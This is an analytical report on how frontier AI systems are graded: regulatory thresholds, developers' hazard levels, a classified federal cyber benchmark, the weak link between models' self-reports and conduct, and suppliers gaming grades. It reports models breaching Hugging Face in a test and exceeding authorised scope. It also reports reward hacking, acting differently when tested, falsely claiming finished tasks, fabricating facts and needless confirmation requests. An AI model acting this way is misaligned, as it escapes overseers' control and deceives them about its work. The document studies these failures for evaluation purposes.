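American proposals have used higher thresholds, including one based on cost instead of computing operations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports the main threshold in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the cost-based one.

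| Rule | Line | Status | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | In force | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports to the government |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 operations | Draft of June 2026, from which the FRONTIER Act grew | Transparency, audits, security testing |
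| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, and $500 million in yearly revenue for systems offered to others | In committee in November 2026 | Ability to shut the system down; incident reports within 15 days |

The lower threshold for biological models reflects the fact that the same amount of compute can carry different risks in different fields. A small model that designs proteins could be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements. A threshold in dollars has the added weakness that it shifts with prices. If cloud prices halve, $100 million buys twice as many operations, and a model that the law would once have covered is no longer covered, even though it is just as hazardous.

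The Kill Switch bill is also limited to systems that a company offers to third parties. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model, so the bill as introduced might not have applied.

### From test results to a level

Developers rely mainly on tests of what a model can do. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, defines a capability threshold as an ability that matters in a particular threat scenario and could pose unacceptable risk without effective mitigation. Because the definition assumes no effective mitigation, the level describes the model without its safeguards, and better safeguards can make its release acceptable without lowering its level.

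OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, among other things, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. Automated tests give a first indication of a model's level but don't determine it by formula. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results with more thorough investigations before the company's leadership decides.

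GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical in cybersecurity. The company said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that level. It confirmed the designation in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. The level applies to the model as a whole, but OpenAI limits what each user can do with it. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full capability.

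Anthropic uses separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It placed Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, at CB-1 but not CB-2. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models refuse dangerous biological requests, explains the difference using an earlier model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic applied stronger protections to Opus 4.8 because it could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. The model did not reach CB-2, which concerns help for experts and the pursuit of novel weapons.

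Nobody can test CB-2 directly, since that would mean helping experts design a new weapon. Developers have to use proxies, and they save work by comparing each model with the last. Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6, then said that Opus 4.8 without safeguards would probably match or exceed Opus 4.7. Even if each comparison is sound, models could reach the threshold through a series of gains too small to stand out. Occasionally running the full set of proxy tests would guard against this.

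Google DeepMind also sets an earlier "alert threshold". Its Gemini 3 Pro reached that threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the company deployed precautionary measures even though the model remained below the critical level. This is sensible where tests are imprecise, but *BioTIER* also warns that broad safety filters may block legitimate scientific questions from researchers who pose no danger.

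The developers' levels are also hard to compare. A cyber level from OpenAI and a biological threshold from Anthropic don't belong on one scale. At the end of November 2026 OpenAI proposed common thresholds, with developers proving their safeguards adequate before they pass each one. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company suggested perplexity as one shared measure and called it the closest approximation it had to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

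perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and at one half it would have a perplexity of 2.

Perplexity is more informative than a count of operations because it measures the trained model itself, but the GPT-5 problem remains. Rewarding a model for solving problems can make it much more capable without making it better at predicting text. To compare scores, two companies would also have to use the same text and correct for differences in how their models split it into tokens. And because perplexity measures general ability, it can't show whether a model is dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI did propose other evaluations alongside it, and wanted the first threshold to depend on whether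 developers can still monitor a model's behaviour.

### Hazard and conduct in the same model

A model's hazard level does not measure its conduct. Astra is at OpenAI's highest cyber level, yet there is some evidence that it behaves better than most models in at least one respect. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is judged instead of doing the task. Five models, including Astra and Opus 5.5, had the lowest rates, between 0.7 and 9.5 per cent.

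The evidence is thin because it comes from a press release that gives only the range, and an operator would want to know whether an agent cheats on 7 tasks in 1,000 or on 95. Reward hacking is also only one kind of misconduct, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. The result still shows that someone can measure hazard and conduct separately and get different answers.

OpenAI planned to release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 and then shelved it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the reason was the model's conduct: it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that the company holds back models such as this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. A high cyber level alone can't explain the delay, because OpenAI had already released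 a model at Critical.

The two kinds of evidence call for different responses. If a model is capable of serious harm but behaves well, the main dangers are theft and misuse, and the developer can secure the weights and vet the users. A model that exceeds its instructions needs narrower permissions, closer supervision or more training, because vetting users won't stop it. It may need these measures even if its hazard level is low, since an agent that can't build a weapon can still empty the shop's refund account.

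### A classified benchmark

The US federal government has begun to set its own hazard level. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides for a classified benchmark of cyber capability. A model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the order asks its developer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Participation is voluntary. The threshold depends on capability alone, whereas other American measures use compute or country of origin. R&D World reports that cheap open-weight models fell below the threshold for the time being.

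The administration finalised the framework for these reviews in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable but argues that developers can't predict whether this one will apply to them. They also don't know when the 30 days begin, what happens when they end or how to appeal. During the summer the government used a separate export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. Every customer that depended on those models lost a supplier without warning, regardless of how its own agents had behaved.

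The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres take no money from AI developers, which removes one conflict of interest. But they depend on the government, and some already work for the agencies whose benchmark they would check.

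A Semafor columnist defended the secrecy in August, arguing that the reviews give the government a head start in understanding new cyber capabilities, for both attack and defence. States normally keep such knowledge private, the columnist argued, and nobody seriously expects the government to certify a model as safe. In the columnist's view, publishing a test would also show attackers what the government looks for.

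That is a good reason to classify the test questions and detailed findings, but a weaker one for hiding the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the time limits or the route of appeal. De Mooy points to export controls on encryption, where for decades the government published the key lengths that brought a product under the rules but kept its assessment methods secret. AI developers could likewise know which capabilities trigger a review without seeing the test.

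In the order, "trusted" describes the organisations that receive early access. De Mooy puts the number of these organisations at roughly 100, and the criteria for choosing them are also unpublished. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* criticises capability thresholds in general because they specify what developers must do but leave largely open who else may obtain the capability. Under the order, officials and developers decide this case by case, and a small security firm that is left out can't tell what it would have to change.

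Congress may replace some of this discretion with law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that Democrats, who take control of Congress in 2027, want binding rules. The accord that AI executives signed with Trump in September relies mainly on voluntary measures, including internal and external auditors.

### A scale borrowed from nuclear sites and laboratories

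*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal that names no author or sponsor, would give the United States a public hazard scale. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop it with the Energy Department's national laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have required safeguards. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

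Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check whether the safeguards matched the hazard. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil liability and penalties. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes a separate plan from Senator Maria Cantwell, which would also have the institute write standards according to risk but relies on independent audits before release.

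The November proposal takes its scale from two existing systems. The Energy Department assigns a nuclear facility's hazard category by the harm its radioactive material could do if nothing contained it. A well-run site and a careless one with the same material get the same category, just as a model's safeguards don't change its hazard level. Biosafety levels 1 to 4 describe the precautions a laboratory takes. Biologists grade the organism separately, and the right precautions depend on both the organism and the planned work. AI would need the same separation, because one model may answer customers' questions in one place and design molecules in another. China's Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework 2.0 goes some way towards this. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that the framework puts applications that design pathogens in the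 "major" or "especially major" tier of its five-tier scale.

The nuclear comparison is less convincing on measurement. An inspector can weigh plutonium, and the amount stays the same until someone moves it, but a model's capability depends partly on what people attach to it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed compute threshold, and notes that the boundary moves with a system's tools, permissions and surroundings. A level that examiners assign before release could be too low a month later if someone has given the model better hacking tools.

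Testing the levels against real incidents would help somewhat. The Hugging Face breach can show whether a proposed scale would have put the models involved at a high level, but not how many harmless models the scale would have restricted, because those cause no incidents.

Loss of control is the hardest of the three hazards to fit on such a scale. For weapons and cyberattacks, the agencies can ask what a model would enable a determined person to do. Loss of control may involve no such person, and the danger depends on what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. If two models were equally able to escape supervision but only one ever tried, they would deserve different levels. The agencies would therefore need evidence of how a model behaves before they could assign it a level for this hazard.

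## Whether measured traits predict conduct

Evidence about a model's behavior can come from its answers to questions about itself or from samples of its work. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes a way to turn such evidence into decisions about deployment. Its "Machine Mindprint" would profile a system on traits such as resistance to suggestion and calibration (how well the system's confidence matches its accuracy). Such a profile helps with grading only if its measurements are sound.

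In psychology, a test is reliable if repeated measurements agree, so reliability here is a property of the test, not of the agent. A test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is named for. Its predictive validity, as before, is how well its results forecast later conduct in real use.

A measurement can be perfectly reliable and still capture the wrong thing. Suppose the shop asks its refund agent, in 30 fresh conversations, to rate the statement "I check every claim carefully" from 1 to 5, and the agent always answers 5. The agent's maker may have trained it to describe itself favourably, in which case the rating reflects that training and doesn't show how carefully the agent checks claims. If agents that answer 5 pay as many false claims as agents that answer 3, the rating also has no predictive validity.

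### Asking models about themselves

Giving an agent a questionnaire takes much less effort than watching it work. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' questionnaire answers predict what they do. Twelve models answered two questionnaires written for people, one on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and one on self-control.

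The models then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In a card game, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carried penalties. In a test of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user, they responded to a moral dilemma, saw a user's opposing view and responded again. Other tasks measured social bias and whether a model's confidence was accurate and consistent. The team ran everything under 27 combinations of prompt, randomness setting and repetition.

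About 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent ran in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The directions varied between traits, tasks and model families, so an operator could not simply reverse the predictions. Only the largest Qwen model matched the human pattern clearly more often than chance, in 82 per cent of cases.

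Instructions changed how models described themselves much more than how they acted. When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, self-reported agreeableness rose sharply while sycophancy barely changed. *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 of 14 models reproduced an assigned personality more faithfully in questionnaires than in decisions. So if the shop writes "be cautious" in its agent's instructions and then asks the agent whether it is cautious, the answer will mostly repeat the instruction.

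Yang and colleagues also measured the gap between report and conduct when models had no assigned personality:

gap = average over the five traits of (self-reported score − score shown in decisions)²

The gap between answers and decisions was 0.445 for people and 2.170 for MiniMax-M2.5, the largest of any model tested. A small Qwen model had a gap of 0.189, lower than people's, only because both its answers and its decisions stayed near the middle of the scale. A grader who rewarded small gaps would have favoured a model with hardly any measurable traits.

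### A questionnaire written for machines

These failures might mean that self-reports are uninformative, or only that human personality is the wrong thing to ask a language model about. To find out which, Contreras wrote 300 questions about documented habits of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers (*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, 2026). Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every question 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation.

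The answers to the direct questions fell into five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire was very reliable. Answers to questions in the same group agreed closely (Cronbach's alpha, which measures this agreement and has a maximum of 1, was at least .93), and the same five groups appeared in each half of the data.

Contreras then collected 2,500 samples of behaviour by giving each model 20 ordinary user requests five times each. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the samples on the same five traits, and three AI judges rated all 2,500. The mean correlation between models' self-reports and their human ratings was .09 (95 per cent confidence interval −.07 to .18), where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

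For sorting, .09 is nearly worthless. Suppose an operator puts the half of the models with the higher self-reports in a high tier. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the share of those models that also belong in the top half by human rating is

share = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

where r is the correlation. At .09 the share is 53 per cent, and tossing a coin would give 50. Even at .18 it is only 56 per cent. Human ratings are noisy, so no questionnaire could have matched them perfectly, but Contreras puts the highest achievable correlation between .55 and .78, depending on the trait. That would have put roughly 70 to 80 per cent in the correct half.

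Self-reported verbosity correlated better with human ratings, at .40, though with only 25 models this could still be chance. For guardedness, the correlation was −.14. That trait matters more to a trust tier because it concerns caution, and human ratings of it were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. When Contreras asked about the same habits through short scenarios, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking from direct statements.

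Some of the study's 25 models come from the same families, and its 20 chat requests cover little of what models do. A larger study might find a modest relation between some traits and behaviour. But the questionnaire passed every reliability check and still did not predict behaviour when Contreras compared the two, so an operator should give little weight to a supplier's evidence that its own test is repeatable.

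### When the judge is also a model

Operators often use one model to grade another's work, but a weak questionnaire can look valid if it is checked only against AI judges. On responsiveness, which covers adapting to users and engaging with their requests, self-reports correlated .53 with AI judges' ratings but only .18 with human ratings of the same behaviour.

The agreement is weak support because the judges are also language models. If similar training has given the judges and the models they rate similar ideas of how a good assistant describes itself and writes, their scores can agree without matching what people see. Adding more AI judges would not reveal a bias they all share. Contreras adjusted for the length and formatting of the responses, and the agreement remained.

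The evidence for a shared bias is weak. The difference between .53 and .18 was only just statistically significant (p = .04), in a single test that Contreras did not correct for multiple comparisons. People and judges agreed fairly well on responsiveness (.59), and one underlying trait could still explain all three correlations.

AI judges do better on some narrower tasks. Yang and colleagues had four people score 200 responses using the AI judge's rubric, which set out what each score meant for a particular decision. The judge was within one level of the median human score in 98.5 per cent of cases. An operator can therefore use an AI judge, but should first compare its scores with people's on the same trait and the same kind of work.

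### Better questions, under narrower conditions

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), which shares some researchers with *The Personality Illusion*, argues that the earlier tests were too hard. Broad personality traits predict particular actions poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. The study therefore compared the Big Five with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which ask about a specific action in a specific setting. A model was asked whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, rather than whether it saw itself as cautious.

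They tested 11 models on four tasks. In one condition the questions and the task shared a conversation, so the model's answers were still in front of it when it acted. In the other, the task began in a new conversation. The specific questions gave these correlations:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
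| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

On the first three tasks the Big Five reached at most .07, even in the same conversation. The specific questions averaged .40 on those tasks, about what psychologists find when they compare people's intentions with their actions. The specific questions predicted conduct well there, so the choice of questions explains part of the earlier failure.

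Questionnaires predict a model's behaviour only under conditions that an operator can seldom count on. The questions must concern the exact behaviour, and either the answers must stay in the conversation or the behaviour must depend on something more stable than the current prompt. Bias was stable in this sense, since models behaved almost identically with and without the questionnaire in the conversation. Sycophancy was not, and several models reversed their conduct once the questionnaire was gone, because the questions had influenced the behaviour they were supposed to predict. Across all tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation between answers and behaviour when the two were measured in separate conversations.

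The correlation for bias was strong (−.66), but a model tended to show more bias when it reported a firmer intention to avoid it, so an operator would have done better to ignore the answers than to take them at face value.

Kocielnik and colleagues tested each model separately, varying the prompt, the randomness setting and the wording to see whether its answers and conduct changed together, whereas Contreras compared different models, as a grading scheme must. A model's answers could closely track changes in its own conduct without showing whether it is more honest than another model.

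The two papers disagree about whether to use self-reports to choose between models. Kocielnik and colleagues call them useful for this, because differences between models' self-reports correlate with differences in their behaviour. Contreras offers the new questionnaire for research only and advises against using it to select models or certify their safety. Specific questions may well distinguish models better than broad ones, but the correlations in the table aren't enough to show whether they do.

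The papers largely agree about certification. Kocielnik and colleagues warn that self-reports used in place of behavioural tests "may produce misleading safety certifications". Their example is an audit that asks a model about sycophancy and tests for it in the same conversation. The model would appear well controlled in the audit, but users would see uncontrolled behaviour because their conversations don't include the questionnaire. They recommend putting the questions and the test in separate conversations.

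### Tests that miss what users meet

Performance tests can also miss changes in conduct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a gap between models' performance in tests and in real use. In one example, models tuned for warmth made more errors than the originals despite similar benchmark scores. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which reports that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic.

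A shop that wants a warm refund agent might tune it to sound kinder and then rerun a general benchmark. The score might stay the same even if the agent had become more willing to accept a customer's false account of a purchase. To detect that change, the shop would have to test the tuned agent on conversations like those it will have with customers.

### Forecasting faults from old conversations

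OpenAI has tried on a large scale to predict a model's conduct before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next response. An AI grader checked these responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harassment, help with violent crime and false claims to have finished a task. The team used the share of responses showing each kind as its forecast for real use, and ran the same grader on real traffic after release.

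The main test concerned GPT-5.4, with forecasts based on conversations with GPT-5.2 and outcomes from about 700,000 conversations in March 2026. The team registered three hypotheses in advance:

1. The simulation would forecast better than simply assuming that each fault would stay as common as it was with the previous model.
2. It would forecast better than OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which reuse prompts that had previously made models misbehave.
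3. No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 responses in 100,000.

The first hypothesis failed. The simulation did better than the rival forecasts in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average (p = .66). For the second hypothesis, it did better in 6 of the 9 categories that the Challenging Prompts cover (p = .047). According to the paper, this should not count as confirmation, because the researchers corrected an error in the rival forecasts after seeing the outcomes. An audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, which is consistent with the third hypothesis. That conclusion assumes that the audit would notice anything occurring at least ten times in the sample.

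The timing also weakens the claim to predict safety before release. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March, before GPT-5.4 came out, but those supported neither of the first two hypotheses. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts were blind, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

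Some individual forecasts were impressive and others were badly wrong. These are rates per 100,000 responses:

| Fault | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
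| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Support for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. GPT-5.4 did this about 21 times as often as forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and estimate that with a perfect environment the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. They say they have since fixed the main suspected cause, but they will need another release to test whether the forecasts have improved.

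The way the team scored its forecasts affects what the averages mean. For each category the score was

score = −[k × ln p + (1 − k) × ln(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast rate, k is the actual rate and lower is better. This rule rewards honest forecasts, but common faults move the average far more than rare ones. The simulation's large gain on false statements about tools almost cancelled its large loss on fabricated facts. The near-fourfold underestimate for extremism hardly counted, although an operator might care about that category most.

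The simulation was most useful when the rate of a fault changed substantially. Over three successive releases, 13 of the forecasts that could be compared with the Challenging Prompts concerned a fault whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the Challenging Prompts in 7. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast was more accurate than the previous model's rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed this much, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

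Forecast and actual rates across those releases also had a correlation of .91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds because some faults are always much more common than others, a pattern last year's figures would also show.

Tests that use old conversations are also harder for a model to recognise than ordinary tests, so it has less opportunity to behave better because it knows it is being tested. When the team asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5 per cent of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones.

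### From chat to agents that act

The GPT-5.4 results don't apply directly to the shop's refund agent. They exclude business accounts, software built on OpenAI's models and conversations with attached files, and each simulation covers only the next response. The refund agent also changes things outside the conversation. The shop can't let an untested agent make real payments, so it has to simulate the payment function and the order database.

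Williams and colleagues simulated coding-agent sessions using about 120,000 records of their own employees' coding agents. A second model supplied the results that the tools would have returned, using the original record, a copy of the code, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6 per cent of the time when the second model had none of these aids and 49.5 per cent of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A simulation with tools can therefore look real to a model, but the team has not yet reported how its forecasts for such agents compared with their later conduct.

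An independent assessor could make less accurate forecasts of a model's behaviour without its developer's private records. Repeating the chat forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, raised the typical error from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, but the forecasts were still right about which of two models behaved better 63.9 per cent of the time. The models and the WildChat conversations all came from OpenAI, so the method may do worse for other developers.

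Simulations are still unlikely to catch very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10 per cent chance of containing it. One proposed remedy is to deliberately sample more of the dangerous situations and correct for that afterwards, but this can't help with a danger that arises only from a tool no earlier model had.

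### Which measurements belong in a tier

A self-report should not raise an agent's tier, because a reassuring answer is not evidence of safety. It can help an operator decide what to test, since a model that reports unusual tolerance for risk may deserve a closer look. Operators should compare AI judges' ratings of broad traits with human ratings before relying on them. A benchmark score can support a claim about ability, but operators should not also treat it as a measure of honesty or restraint.

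Samples of behaviour on the operator's own kind of work have the best claim to predict conduct. They can be used to measure the rate of a particular fault, such as undeserved refunds per 1,000 requests, without inferring a trait, which is one of the weaker steps between a measurement and a permission. Before changing the model behind its agent, the shop could replay last month's requests with a simulated payment function and record the fault rates it expects. It should compare these with the old agent's rates, because OpenAI's simulation was no more accurate overall than a forecast that simply reused the old model's rates. If the shop's forecasts later prove wrong, it has grounds to lower the tier or distrust the test.

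The sample also has to be large enough to reveal the fault. AWS scores an agent on its last 50 actions. If an agent fabricated facts as often as GPT-5.4 did, in about 3 responses in 1,000, those 50 actions would include a fabrication only 15 per cent of the time. It would take about 930 actions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

An operator still needs adversarial tests for failures that are too rare to measure by counting. If the refund agent pays $1,000 in a test because a customer's message tells it to, the shop has good reason to cap its payments, however rarely customers write such messages. A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, because the testers may not have thought of the message that would have worked.

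## What happens when systems and makers respond to the measure

If a grade decides what an agent may do, or how well it sells, the agent's supplier has a reason to raise the grade in whatever way is easiest. The result is usually called Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the later wording quoted above and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

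The popular wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is too sweeping, since a shop that turns away agents with very low scores will usually be better off. How badly a measure fails depends on the cause, which may be chance, excessive optimisation or deliberate gaming.

### Chance and excessive optimisation

A measure can mislead even if nobody tries to influence it. Suppose 100 refund agents all decide 95 per cent of requests correctly, and a shop tests each of them on 500 old requests. Luck alone will give the best of them a score of about 97 per cent, and the shop that buys it will get a 95 per cent agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drafting basketball players on height alone, and suggests that it is the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because statistics can correct for it:

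expected accuracy = group average + w × (score − group average)

Here w is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between agents. If the agents' true accuracy has a standard deviation of one percentage point and chance adds variation of about the same size, w is about one half, and an agent that scores 97 in a group averaging 95 has an estimated accuracy of about 96. When every agent takes a test of the same length, the correction doesn't change their order, but it can move an agent below the cut-off for a tier.

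Optimisation can also push an agent beyond the range in which the measure matches the goal. Among ordinary refund agents, fewer customer complaints probably go with better decisions. But if a supplier trains an agent hard enough to avoid complaints, it may end up refunding everyone who asks. The shop could not have predicted this from more data on ordinary agents, because none of them behaves this way.

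El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage from optimising a measure depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. If very large gaps are common enough (a "long tail"), optimising the measure can work against the goal. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm. The agent that pays everyone is a strong case, since each complaint it avoids costs the shop money.

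An agent can end up outside the conditions it was tested in, even without further training, because other agents change its environment. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its evaluation in a marketplace with a handful of rivals. Six months later it may compete with dozens for the same slots, and its old test result no longer applies.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) list another mechanism, in which the measure and the goal share a cause but neither affects the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be long, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and the model it scores will then write longer answers that are no better.

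That study left deliberate gaming out of its results because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate the measure themselves, though the researchers thought later ones might. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported in the *International AI Safety Report* that models were exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often. Suppliers, however, can game a grade without a capable model, and their incentives are easier to analyse.

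### When gaming pays

The standard model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). One player, Jury, publishes a rule that accepts or rejects subjects according to their features. The other, Contestant, knows the rule and can spend money or effort to change those features before Jury applies it. Jury wants its decisions to be correct for the subject as it was before any change. Contestant wants to be accepted without spending too much of either.

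In the model, acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so moving from one to the other gains 2. Contestant therefore changes its features from x to an acceptable y only if

cost(x, y) < 2

A subject games the rule when the better grade is worth more than the money or effort needed to get it. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with the number of books in a household, which predicts a child's success at school. If schools selected pupils on that basis, parents could buy books and leave them unread.

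Suppose only refund agents with an original test score of at least 80 are sound. A supplier can coach its agent for the test at $1,000 a point, which raises the score without improving the agent. A place in the top tier brings $10,000 in extra sales.

| Original score | Sound? | Cost of reaching 80 | Passes a cut-off of 80? | Cost of reaching 90 | Passes a cut-off of 90? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
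| 65 | No | $15,000 | No | $25,000 | No |
| 72 | No | $8,000 | Yes | $18,000 | No |
| 78 | No | $2,000 | Yes | $12,000 | No |
| 82 | Yes | $0 | Yes | $8,000 | Yes |
| 88 | Yes | $0 | Yes | $2,000 | Yes |
| 95 | Yes | $0 | Yes | $0 | Yes |

With a cut-off of 80, two unsound agents reach the top tier through coaching. With a cut-off of 90, coaching them that far would cost more than the tier is worth, and every agent gets the right grade. But the suppliers of two sound agents have to spend a total of $10,000 on useless coaching, and if either supplier refuses, its agent is wrongly distrusted.

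The higher cut-off also works only while all suppliers face the same costs. A large supplier that can coach for $500 a point could spend $9,000 to raise its unsound agent's score from 72 to 90 and pass. Any scheme that relies on expense to deter gaming will tend to favour suppliers with money and experience of the test.

In the model, every change is cosmetic, but a supplier might spend the $8,000 on making its agent better. The test's designer can encourage this by making real improvement the cheapest way to raise the score. In the refund case, testing the agent on requests the supplier has never seen would encourage improvement more than raising the cut-off, because coaching the agent on old requests would no longer be worthwhile.

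Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal rule for a broad class of costs, including those that depend only on what each set of features costs to acquire, such as the price of the extra books. They tested the method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily change some features of a message, but removing its link to malware defeats its purpose. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and they had misjudged how hard it was for spammers to change each feature.

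When costs follow no such pattern, Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating the best rule is intractable in general, on the usual assumption that P ≠ NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, under a similar assumption, no efficient method can always find even a local optimum, a rule that small changes would not improve. These results concern the worst case, so a shop can still choose a sensible cut-off on a single score, but they make it unlikely that anyone will find a general method for producing grades that can't be gamed.

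Credit scoring has long relied on secrecy as a defence, but Hardt and colleagues object that details leak and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Hood advises issuers to publish their methods, partly to guard against inflated scores. Publication lets outsiders find a badly built score, but it also shows suppliers which features to work on. An issuer could publish the method and keep the individual test cases secret, much as an examination board publishes its syllabus but not next year's questions.

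### Starting again under a new identity

The same comparison of gain and cost applies to identities. Under Sato's draft, software that obtains a new identity loses its old record and returns to the neutral 0.5. For an agent with a score of 0.2, that is worth 0.3. The Tier 1 agent in Hood's example, with its score of 0.30, would also gain by starting again. Whoever controls such an agent has a reason to register it again whenever

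value of a newcomer's score − value of the present score > cost of a new identity

Under Sato's draft, a newcomer's 0.5 counts for less than an earned 0.5. Scores based on fewer than 20 sessions carry a low-confidence flag, which blocks promotion, and operators can write rules that refuse flagged agents. But the flag does little to stop an agent from regaining lost authority under new credentials. In Sato's worked example, a person gives a new agent the second of three levels of authority. An agent demoted to the first level could therefore return at the second, unless the person issuing its new credentials recognised it, as they probably would within a single organisation.

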